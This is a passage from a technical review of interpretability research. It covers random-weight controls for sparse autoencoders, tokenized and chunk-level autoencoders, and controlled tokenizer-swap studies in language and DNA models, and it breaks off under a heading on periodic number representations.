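$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random versions, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth, so even the late layers mostly produced features that were active on only one or a few tokens.

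Entropy separates trained from random models only when combined with the auto-interpretability score, because the noise control's features also have high entropy. They respond to many tokens with no pattern that a description could capture. In the random versions, descriptions tended to fit worse as features responded to more tokens. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

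Heap and colleagues present the measure as a first step. It can overstate or understate how much an individual feature depends on context. A feature for punctuation marks has high entropy but needs no context, while a feature that is active on "maps" only when the word is a verb has zero entropy but cannot come from the embedding table.

### Labels that a single token cannot supply

Heap and colleagues note that earlier research found clearer differences between trained and random networks, with auto-interpretability scores distinguishing a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Their own results for the smallest Pythia models are similar. They suggest that larger autoencoders have more specific features, which would make the scoring task easier. If many of those features respond to single tokens, this could also explain why random versions of larger models score closer to the trained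 ones.

The difference was even larger for board games. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on small transformers that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. It scored the features from 0 to 1 on coverage (how well the best single feature matches each fact about the board) and reconstruction (how well the features together recover the whole position). On a network with random weights, coverage was 0.11 for chess and 0.27 for Othello, and reconstruction was 0.01 and 0.08. On the trained networks, the features recovered the boards well.

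Heap and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Many concepts in language are rare and belong to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. But the scoring also differs. A feature can score well on auto-interpretability with any accurate description, including "active on the word small". Coverage and reconstruction measure only how well features capture facts about the board, which a single move does not determine.

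Proteins provide a similar test with labels from biology. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a version of ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, with six layers and 8 million parameters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 has one token for each type of amino acid, so a single token carries little information about the function of that part of the protein. Simon and Zou trained autoencoders with 10,240 features on each layer and compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-annotated proteins.

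They counted a match when the F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. F1 combines precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of a feature's active positions that carry the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated regions in which the feature is active at least once. As a control, they shuffled the values within every weight matrix of ESM-2 and repeated the whole procedure.

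| | Matching features in a layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons, trained ESM-2 | Up to 46 | Up to 15 |
| Autoencoder features, trained ESM-2 | Up to 2,548 | Up to 143 |
| Autoencoder features, shuffled ESM-2 | 0 | 0 |

Shuffling removed all the annotated concepts, including zinc fingers, catalytic sites and the sequences that direct a protein to the mitochondria. Token identity survived, and the shuffled network still had hundreds of features that each matched one type of amino acid. Such features do not count as biological concepts. For example, a disulfide bond joins two cysteines, so a cysteine feature would find every bond, but it would also be active on every unbonded cysteine.

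Simon and Zou tried 20 autoencoders per layer for the trained network and six settings per layer for the shuffled one, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap between thousands and zero. The control is good evidence that the matches depend on training, but it does not show how complex the learned computation is. Some of the concepts are short, well-conserved sequence patterns, such as the Nudix box, which a simple search for runs of amino acids might also find. Scoring such a search on the same 433 concepts would provide a baseline that shuffled weights cannot.

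### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the autoencoder normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They tested three restrictions on either the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions:

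- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder trains.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their main tests on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders with 73,728 features. The table gives results for one common type of autoencoder with about 160 features active per token, averaged over three training runs. The top row gives the scores an uninformative autoencoder would get.

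| | Explained variance | Predicting a concept from one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0 | 0.50 | About 0.50 |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The middle column is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a property, such as sentiment or programming language, using only the single most relevant feature. Causal editing swaps feature values to change one fact, such as placing Paris in Japan, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at these two goals, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail at the first and succeed at the second.

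On a fourth measure, auto-interpretability, the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the restricted autoencoders match fully trained ones. Their main comparison takes the best restricted version for each measure, but no single version comes close on all of them. The version with a frozen decoder predicts concepts well, but its editing score is only 0.05 above that of an edit that does nothing. Across two language models and several types of autoencoder, the fully trained version was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on concept prediction and editing, even with only three runs each. At layer 19 of Gemma, even the fully trained autoencoder scored just 0.51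 on editing, which left almost no room for a difference.

The soft-frozen decoder also doesn't stay fully random during training. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a decoder direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value and still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of fully aligning with a given feature of the model, but partial alignment may be enough for these tests.

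Their result does expose a problem with auto-interpretability scores. The score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder trains freely under both decoder restrictions. A score of 0.88 is therefore evidence that the encoder found readable patterns in Gemma's hidden states, but not that Gemma uses the feature's decoder direction.

Sparse autoencoders failed more clearly on artificial data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore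 reconstruct its data well and still miss most of the features.

### Whether the metric or the inference is at fault

Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that sparse autoencoders describe random networks correctly, since a random network performs a simple computation when it preserves the structure of its input. Each of its hidden states reflects the current token, so "active on small" can be a true description of one of its features, and that feature should score highly. On this view, the autoencoder and the metric both work, and the mistake is to infer that the network learned a feature because the feature is readable.

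The protein results support this defence. The same method found only amino acids in the shuffled network but many biological concepts in the trained one, as a faithful method should. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score does not establish that the features reflect learned computation, which is compatible with this defence.

This defence of auto-interpretability scores is incomplete, however. The "Stark" feature was simple and real, but the language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which fits none of its top examples. The scores also stayed similar when Heap and colleagues cut the autoencoder's number of features to twice the number of dimensions and allowed only four to be active at a time, even though reconstruction became clearly worse.

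*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found further problems in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. In repeated tests of one autoencoder, auto-interpretability scores varied so little that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be reliable. But when Chanin compared four similar designs, the random seed and the stage of training affected this score more than the design did. Two other measures, which test whether removing certain features removes a concept, could get worse as the autoencoder trained.

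Apart from reconstruction error, the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit was a version of concept prediction that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Even a perfectly reliable version would not show where a concept comes from. For example, single-token features could be enough to identify the language of a text, and a random network has many such features. The test therefore still needs a comparison with random weights or with the input alone.

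### A lookup table for the current token

Another response is to change the autoencoder so that it does not use its features to represent tokens. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined a widely used autoencoder for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They estimated that 35% to 45% of its features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. At layer 8, 76% of the features responded to at least one token presented without context.

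Dooms and Wilhelm give two reasons. First, even in deep layers, a hidden state stays similar to the one the model would produce from the last few tokens alone. Second, some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others, so an autoencoder reduces its average error most by reconstructing the common ones. The second reason agrees with the results on artificial data, where autoencoders recovered mainly the most common directions.

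Their tokenized autoencoder stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary and adds the current token's vector to the usual sum of features, $b + Dz$:

$$\hat h = b + Dz + L_t$$

where $L_t$ is the entry for the current token $t$ in a lookup table. Dooms and Wilhelm set each entry's starting value from the hidden state that the model produces when it reads only a start marker and that token, then train the table with the rest of the autoencoder. The lookup vector supplies the part of the reconstruction that depends only on the current token, and the features have to supply what context adds. The encoder works as before, so it can still produce single-token features, but they now reduce the error much less.

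On layer 8 of GPT-2, the tokenized autoencoders matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they reached an ordinary autoencoder's final quality 6 to 10 times faster. The benefit also appeared in Pythia 1.4B. Replacing the hidden states at layer 12 with an ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's prediction error by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the tokenized version. At layer 20 the increases were 15.5% and 12.1%, although Dooms and Wilhelm had trained these autoencoders only briefly.

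Fewer than 5% of the features in the tokenized autoencoders responded to any single token. This figure may not be directly comparable with the earlier 76%, because the thresholds could differ. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored small samples of features by hand, without knowing which autoencoder each one came from. They rated complexity from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep meaning) and consistency from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (a pattern without exceptions).

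| Type of autoencoder | Complexity, ordinary / tokenized | Consistency, ordinary / tokenized |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1 / 2.9 | 3.6 / 3.4 |
| Top-k (fixed number of active features) | 1.7 / 3.0 | 3.4 / 4.2 |

The remaining features score as more complex and about as consistent, though Dooms and Wilhelm call these scores preliminary. Features for common token pairs can also remain, because the table has entries only for single tokens.

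However, the lookup table can include what the trained layers contribute as well as what the front-end contributes. Its entry for "Nairobi" at layer 8 can include anything that the first eight layers compute from that token alone, such as the fact that Nairobi is in Kenya. A token-level feature in a trained network may therefore reflect learned knowledge, so removing it could remove part of what training added. To separate the two contributions, a researcher could compare the table's entries with the model's input embeddings, or with the entries for a network whose upper layers are random.

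### Features for passages instead of tokens

An autoencoder can also describe longer stretches of text instead of single tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026) that training on individual tokens favours surface features. The autoencoder has to rebuild every token's hidden state from a limited number of features, so wording and formatting take up features that could represent meaning. Their example is "wait", which often appears when a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. A feature for the word would be active on "Please wait by the entrance" but inactive when a change of plan is expressed in other words.

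Their chunk-level autoencoders work on the average hidden state over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs that average, and another, Cross-Chunk, uses it to predict the average for the neighbouring passage in the same document. The language model processes the two passages separately, so neither passage's hidden states contain information from the other. A shared topic helps with the prediction, while details of wording help little.

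Wang and colleagues compared these with two token-level autoencoders on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B, using the same billion tokens and the same number of features. They sampled 1,000 features at random from each autoencoder and examined ten texts that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the texts shared a concept that no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. This test was passed by 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features and 17.2% of a standard token-level autoencoder's. Averaging roughly doubled the share of high-level features, but about two thirds still failed the test.

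The difference was larger in a test of backtracking, where a line of reasoning changes course. Wang and colleagues rewrote passages to remove cue words such as "wait" but keep the change of course. Mean-Chunk's best feature for backtracking detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from both token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. On the original reasoning passages, with cue words, a token-level autoencoder did best overall. This is good evidence that token-level features for reasoning can depend heavily on particular words.

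When two passages from the same document shared few words, Cross-Chunk ranked the correct partner among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better token-level autoencoder.

A chunk-level feature cannot show which token in a passage carries the information, because it is based on an average over tokens. A high-level feature also does not have to come from learned computation. The average hidden state of a passage includes the average of its input embeddings, and Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors can already identify topics and emotions. Wang and colleagues' test for high-level features excludes fixed phrases, but a feature could still pass by responding to a broad set of related words. Training chunk-level autoencoders on a network with the trained embedding table and random upper layers would show how many of the 34.8% need more than vocabulary.

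## Training the same model with a different tokenizer

A random-weight control leaves the token boundaries as they are, so it cannot show whether a probe relies on them. To test this, a researcher has to retrain the model on the same text with a different tokenizer. A structure that appears with one tokenizer but not with another depends in some way on how the tokenizer splits the text.

### What else changes with the tokenizer

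Swapping the tokenizer always changes something else too, whatever the researcher holds constant. A larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table, and many language models have a second table of the same size for scoring the possible next tokens. If each vector has 2,048 numbers, the two tables together hold about 1 million parameters for a vocabulary of 259 tokens and about 1 billion for one of 256,000. Different tokenizers also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, which changes how much computation the network does per word.

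| Held constant | What then differs |
|---|---|
| Number of training tokens | Amount of text the model reads |
| Amount of training text | Number of training steps |
| Size of the network above the embeddings | Total number of parameters |
| Total number of parameters | Size of the network above the embeddings |
| Context window in tokens | Amount of text the model can see at once |

The usual measure of a language model, its average loss per token, is not comparable across tokenizers either, because a long token is harder to predict than a short one. Researchers therefore divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes:

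$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p(t \mid \text{earlier tokens})}{\text{number of bytes in the text}}$$

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) used this measure and several benchmarks to compare models whose tokenizers differed in training text, rules for splitting text beforehand, or algorithm. Statistics of how efficiently a tokenizer encodes information correlated with how well the model predicted text, with a rank correlation of up to 0.80. Task accuracy correlated instead with how the tokenizer handled digits and line breaks. Swapping one complete tokenizer for another changes all these properties together, so it can show that the tokenizer matters but not which property is responsible.

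### Fourteen tokenizers and one architecture

In *TokSuite*, the largest controlled swap so far, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 language models with the same architecture, each with about a billion parameters, not counting the embeddings. Each model used the tokenizer of a different existing model. The smallest vocabulary, ByT5's, has 259 tokens and represents text as single bytes. The largest have about 256,000. The training text was in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

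Random starting weights could also make the models differ, so Altıntaş and colleagues matched these weights across models where they could. They merged the 14 vocabularies into one list, drew a random starting vector for every entry, and gave each model the vectors for its own tokens. If two tokenizers both have a token for "museum", it starts from the same vector in both models. Most of the other weights also start identical.

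Every model trained on about 100 billion tokens, with the documents in the same order. That was 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 477 gigabytes for XGLM, whose tokens are the longest on average. The context window was always 4,096 tokens, which holds about 4,000 bytes for ByT5 and almost 20,000 for XGLM. All 14 models finished with similar values of what Altıntaş and colleagues call bits per byte. However, they describe calculating it by dividing the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which does not correct for how much text a token covers.

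They then tested how well each model copes with altered text. The main test has 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", which native speakers translated into the other four languages. Smaller sets cover arithmetic and science. Annotators altered the questions in ways that keep the meaning, for example by adding typing errors, leaving out accents, or replacing plain letters with decorative Unicode ones. With about 5,000 items in all, the score is the relative drop in accuracy,

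$$\frac{\text{accuracy on original questions} - \text{accuracy on altered questions}}{\text{accuracy on original questions}}$$

so lower is better. The table shows seven of the models.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | English spelling and grammar errors | Decorative letters | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
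| Comma | 64,000 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The effect is clearest in XGLM's result on decorative letters. Its tokenizer converts many of these letters to plain ones before splitting the text, so the altered question often reaches the network as the same tokens as the original. The network does not have to learn anything about decorative letters, but it also cannot tell the two versions apart or write in the decorative style.

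ByT5 plausibly scores low on spelling errors because a typing error changes only a byte or two of its input, but can make other tokenizers split the word quite differently. When the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days) is one letter out of place, mBERT's tokenizer produces the pieces gün, s, ay and ısı. Altıntaş and colleagues can only speculate about the reason for TokenMonster's score. Its tokenizer learned its vocabulary from English alone, but it tends to give a word the same tokens wherever it appears, whereas many other tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front.

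### How large the differences are compared with noise

Thirteen of the 14 models have an average drop between 0.22 and 0.27. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama 3.2 version from three different random seeds and got drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. Most of the differences between tokenizers are therefore not much larger than the differences between repeated runs with the same tokenizer. Only TokenMonster's 0.17 is clearly outside that range. Its lower accuracy on the original English questions, 88% against 98% for the Gemma 2 version, does little to explain its smaller drop. With four answer options, a model that fell to guessing would drop by 0.72 from 88% and by 0.74 from 98%.

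The amount of training text may explain some of the remaining gaps. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on identical text, which took 62% more training steps for Comma than for Llama 3.2.

| Tokenizer | Average drop, same number of tokens | Average drop, same text |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

They take the similar averages as evidence that robustness depends on the tokenizer and not on the amount of text. But Comma's lead over the other three disappeared when the text was the same, as one would expect if it came from the token budget or from chance. Scale also matters somewhat. A version of the Llama 3.2 model with 7 billion parameters had a drop of 0.22, compared with 0.26 for the versions with 1 billion and 300 million. The evidence is stronger for particular effects with a known cause,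 like XGLM's, than for the general conclusion that the tokenizer is the dominant factor in robustness.

How a benchmark scores answers can also affect the comparison. These tests present several possible answers and take the one the model gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) compares two rules for deciding which tokens belong to the answer when a prompt and an answer are joined. The rules give the same results for 12 of the 14 tokenizers, but not for BLOOM or TokenMonster, the apparent winner.

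*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) tested the same models on ordinary benchmarks. On an English test of analogies, the model with mBERT's tokenizer scored 0.36, while the other 13 scored between 0.70 and 0.82. Guessing would score 0.25. So a model with a particular tokenizer can have an unremarkable average score and still do very badly on one task.

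TokSuite measures only which answers the models choose, and there appears to be no published analysis of their internal representations. The weights are public, so a researcher could train the same kind of probe on each of the 14 models without having to train the models themselves.

### A French benchmark that depended on the answer words

A tokenizer can also change a score by affecting how the benchmark measures the model, with little change in what the model knows. Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, found a likely case while preparing an entry for BabyLM, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words. Their 125-million-parameter model was trained on 92 million words of French. When they redesigned the training text and the tokenizer together, its score on a set of translated language tasks fell from 51.0 to 43.3. To find the cause, they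 trained four more models from the original recipe, changing at most one part in each.

| Training text | Vocabulary | Language tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50,000 | 51.0 | 83.5 |
| Redesigned | 16,000 | 43.3 | 82.7 |
| Original, in a new order | 50,000 | 46.1 | 83.1 |
| With 15 million words of instructions | 50,000 | 50.7 | 83.3 |
| With 38 million words of selected Wikipedia articles | 50,000 | 50.7 | 83.1 |
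| Original, in a new order | 16,000 | 43.5 | 82.7 |

Of the four new models, only the one with the smaller vocabulary scored as low as the redesigned model. Wasserman and Beauchemin attribute this to the scoring method, which compares the probabilities of single answer tokens such as "oui" and "non". These probabilities depend on what else is in the vocabulary. With a smaller vocabulary, for example, "non" might also be the first piece of longer words, which would make that token more common in training.

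The redesigned model's answers fit this explanation. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it answered "non" 97.6% of the time, although "oui" was correct for 62.2%. Always answering "non" would score 37.8%, regardless of what the model understood. The grammar test compares whole sentences instead of single answer words, and there the smaller vocabulary lowered the score by only 0.4 points. But the redesigned model was also trained on new text, so its preference for "non" can't be attributed to the tokenizer alone.

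The experiment also shows that such comparisons can be noisy. The first and third models in the table have the same recipe and differ only in sentence order, which was shuffled with a different seed, yet their scores on the language tasks are 4.9 points apart. The direct test of the tokenizer, which compares the third model with the last, gives a difference of only 2.6 points, which on its own could easily be due to chance.

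The case is a little stronger across all six models, because the two with the smaller vocabulary have the two lowest scores. If the scores were in random order, this would happen one time in 15. Besides splitting words differently, the smaller tokenizer learned its vocabulary from a different selection of text, and its embedding table has about 26 million fewer parameters, a fifth of the whole model. Settling the matter would take several runs with each tokenizer.

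### English and DNA with matched models

DNA makes it easier to separate the effect of the data from that of the tokenizer, because researchers can split the same sequence in very different ways. A DNA sequence is a long string written with four letters. A k-mer is a run of k letters, so a 6-mer tokenizer splits the string into blocks of six and has 4⁶ = 4,096 possible tokens. Byte pair encoding (BPE) instead merges letters that often occur together, as it does for text, and produces tokens of varying length.

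Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026), in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, trained five models on English with BPE, five on plant DNA with BPE, and five on plant DNA with 6-mers. All 15 were BERT models with 90 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096, trained on about 5 billion tokens to predict hidden tokens from the tokens around them. The five models in each group read the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The two DNA groups used different tokenizers on the same data, and the two BPE groups used the same kind of tokenizer on different data.

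Rochkoulets and colleagues first compared the embedding tables within each group. For every token, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in two models and measured how much the lists overlapped. They also rotated one model's table to fit the other's as closely as possible and measured how similar the matching vectors were.

| | Overlap of nearest neighbours | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
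| English, BPE | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| DNA, BPE | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| DNA, 6-mers | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Changing the data lowered the overlap by 0.15, while switching the DNA tokenizer changed it by only 0.02. With either tokenizer, the arrangement of tokens in a DNA model's embedding table varies considerably between training runs. Anyone who interprets that arrangement biologically should check it in several runs.

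They also estimated how sensitive the models' predictions are to each weight $\theta_i$, using the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information,

$$F_{ii} = \mathbb E\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log P(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

where $x$ is the visible sequence and $y$ the hidden tokens. In the English models, most of the total came from the transformer layers, which combine information from different positions. In both groups of DNA models, the embeddings dominated. Rochkoulets and colleagues suggest that the DNA models may hardly use the relationships between tokens. They did not test this directly, for instance by scrambling the surrounding sequence and checking whether the predictions change.

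Their conclusion that the tokenizer had little effect on any of their measures does not hold for the models' predictions. They measured how far these are from giving every token the same probability, which for 4,096 tokens is

$$D = \log_2 4096 - H = 12 - H$$

where $H$ is the average entropy of the predictions in bits. $D$ was more than 10 bits for English, about 3 for DNA with BPE and less than 1 for DNA with 6-mers. So the choice of DNA tokenizer changed this measure at least threefold. This does not mean that the BPE models understood DNA better. If some BPE tokens are much more common than others, a model can move well away from equal probabilities just by learning the frequencies, without using context at all.

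### Pairs of published DNA models

Researchers can avoid retraining by comparing existing models that have different tokenizers. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) did this with 40 published DNA models. They trained linear probes on each model's output vectors for 100 tasks, such as recognizing the sequences that switch genes on. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predicted and true classes and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

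They found 11 pairs of models with the same type of architecture and the same type of training data but different tokenizers.

| Comparison | Architecture and data | Pairs | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE minus k-mers | Encoder, many species | 5 | −0.005 to +0.015 |
| BPE minus k-mers | Decoder, many species | 1 | +0.032 |
| Single letters minus BPE | Encoder, human | 2 | +0.033 and +0.038 |
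| BPE minus a custom vocabulary (BioFM) | Decoder, human | 2 | +0.125 and +0.134 |
| Mixed DNA and protein vocabulary (LucaOne) minus k-mers | Encoder, many species | 1 | +0.017 |

No tokenizer is best in every case, and Ledneva and colleagues say that the gaps are associated with the tokenizer, not caused by it. The models in a pair also differ in their exact training data, training length and size, with size differing by up to about twofold. The pairs are not independent, since both single-letter comparisons use the same single-letter model and both BioFM comparisons use BioFM. Genomics-FM, which they count as a k-mer model, combines k-mers with BPE.

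Omni-DNA-300M and Omnina-220M are both BPE decoders trained on many species, so they match on every factor that Ledneva and colleagues control. Their scores differ by 0.11, which suggests how large a gap the remaining differences between models can produce. This gap is larger than nine of the 11 tokenizer gaps and close to the other two, which involve BioFM. The tokenizer comparisons are therefore weak evidence that any of these tokenizers is better, though the five small gaps between BPE and k-mers agree with the small effect on embeddings in the retrained DNA models.

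### A structure made of spaces

In one small language model, researchers found an internal structure that they themselves attribute partly to the tokenizer. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They looked at how each head affects the prediction of a token $y$ after a context $x$, using a quantity called susceptibility. To estimate it, they make many small random changes to the trained weights and compute

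$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\text{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\right]$$

where $\phi_C$ is the rise in the average loss due to changes in head $C$ alone, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this particular token and $L$ is the average loss. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value that it works against it. Every token in its context thus gets 16 numbers, one for each head, and a method called UMAP draws a map in which tokens with similar numbers lie close together.

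The map is long and thin, with a group of space tokens sticking out like a fin. These spaces follow other spaces, and the further out a token lies, the more spaces come before it, in some cases hundreds. Wang, Baker and colleagues conclude that the model has developed a way of counting spaces, probably spread over many heads, though they have not worked out the mechanism.

The tokenizer was a version of GPT-2's, cut down from about 50,000 tokens to 5,000. It turns the indentation in computer code into long chains of identical space tokens, which the model can count. Wang, Baker and colleagues therefore warn that other tokenizers could lead to different structures. They found a similar overall map in four training runs, but all four used the same tokenizer, so the runs don't test whether a different one would change the map.

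A larger study with the same method doesn't isolate the tokenizer's effect either. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found 510 clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M, which differs from the smaller study's model in architecture and size as well as tokenizer. Many of these clusters also appeared in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But all Pythia models share one tokenizer, so a cluster that the tokenizer helped to create could persist at every size.

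Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, kept the tokenizer and changed the training text instead. In one experiment, they replaced every run of spaces with a single space and retrained the model. The tokens that had made up the fin were spread out towards one end of the map. In another, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a new fin formed, ordered by the number of brackets before each token.

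These experiments are good evidence that long runs in the training data produce the fins. They do not show whether the fins come from repeated characters in the text or repeated tokens in the input, because the two occur together with this tokenizer. The shrunken fin is also harder to interpret than the new one, because Wang and Murfet drew its map from the original text, which contains long runs of spaces that the retrained model had never seen.

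Changing the tokenizer could show whether the fin depends on the characters in the text or on the tokens that encode them. Gemma 2's tokenizer has single tokens for runs of spaces of various lengths, so using it would remove most chains of space tokens without changing the text. If the map still arranged these tokens by the width of the gap, the model would be representing a property of the text. If the fin vanished, it would have depended on the repetition of tokens. The tokenizers of mBERT and XGLM reduce every run in the input to a single space, as Wang and Murfet did in the training text, so the fin should disappear with them under either explanation.

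### Comparing hidden states across tokenizers

Few studies so far have swapped the tokenizer and then examined the model's internals, and most of those concern arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained on addition learned periodic number representations with a three-digit tokenizer but not with a six-digit one. In the addition experiment by Baeumel and colleagues, the tokenization of the answer mattered more than that of the question.

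Doing the same with ordinary text requires choosing which hidden states to compare. A word may be one token in one model and three in another, and summing over its tokens would make the result depend on the token count again. One solution is to compare the models at the last token of each word, where both have processed the same characters. Even then, the input to a model with short tokens may not yet show that the word is complete, since the next token could turn "map" into "maps". Each model also needs its own baseline at layer 0, because a model with a single token for "Nairobi" can store facts about the city in its embedding table, while one that splits the name has to combine the pieces first.

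If a probe could tell the noun "maps" from the verb in all 14 TokSuite models, the quirks of any single vocabulary would be unlikely to explain the result. Word associations in the training text still could, because they are present whichever tokenizer is used, so a comparison with static word embeddings is still needed.

If a probe succeeds with some tokenizers and fails with others, the cause could be the model's input tokens, the tokens it is trained to predict, or the amount of text it was trained on. Training every model on the same text rules out the third cause. Separating the first two would require a model that uses one tokenization for its input and another for its output, as Baeumel and colleagues' small transformers did for sums.

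## Where periodic number representations come from

Researchers have tested one finding with nearly all of these controls. In many language models, the embeddings of numbers contain components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These components could support arithmetic by grouping even numbers, or numbers with the same last digit. Most of these models have a separate token for every number up to several hundred, so the token boundaries do not reveal the digits. Any pattern across these tokens' vectors must therefore come from training, but the pattern may reflect little more than how often each number occurs.

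### Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found periodic components in GPT-2-XL and several other pretrained models. They concluded that models learn these components in pretraining and use them to add. GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on sums scored 99.7%, but its accuracy fell to 27.1% when they removed all components with periods of about ten or less from the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers. The same network trained on sums from random weights reached 94.4% and showed no such components. GPT-2-small trained from random weights scored 54%, but it scored 100% when they gave it a frozen, pretrained embedding table.

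Later work supported this reading. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described three models as representing numbers as points on a helix, with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight line for size. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that the number embeddings of eight language models shared the same 63 strongest frequencies.

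The tool behind these claims is the Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves. Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number $n$, for $n$ from 0 to 999. The strength of the wave with frequency $\nu$ is the squared length of

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}} \sum_{n=0}^{999} e(n)\, e^{-2\pi i \nu n}, \qquad \nu = \frac{k}{1000}$$

The exponential factor is a point that moves around a circle, completing $\nu$ turns with each step from one number to the next. At $\nu = 1/10$, it returns to its start every ten numbers. If the embeddings also repeat every ten numbers, their contributions line up and the sum is large. Otherwise, the contributions mostly cancel. A peak at period $T$ means that the strength at $\nu = 1/T$ is noticeably higher than at nearby frequencies.

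One simple pattern can produce several peaks. Suppose each embedding is a single value, 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for all other numbers. The transform then has equally strong peaks at $\nu$ = 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10, which correspond to periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. A peak at period 2 can therefore appear just because the embeddings treat multiples of ten differently from other numbers, so it does not show that a model distinguishes even from odd numbers.

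### The same peaks without a model

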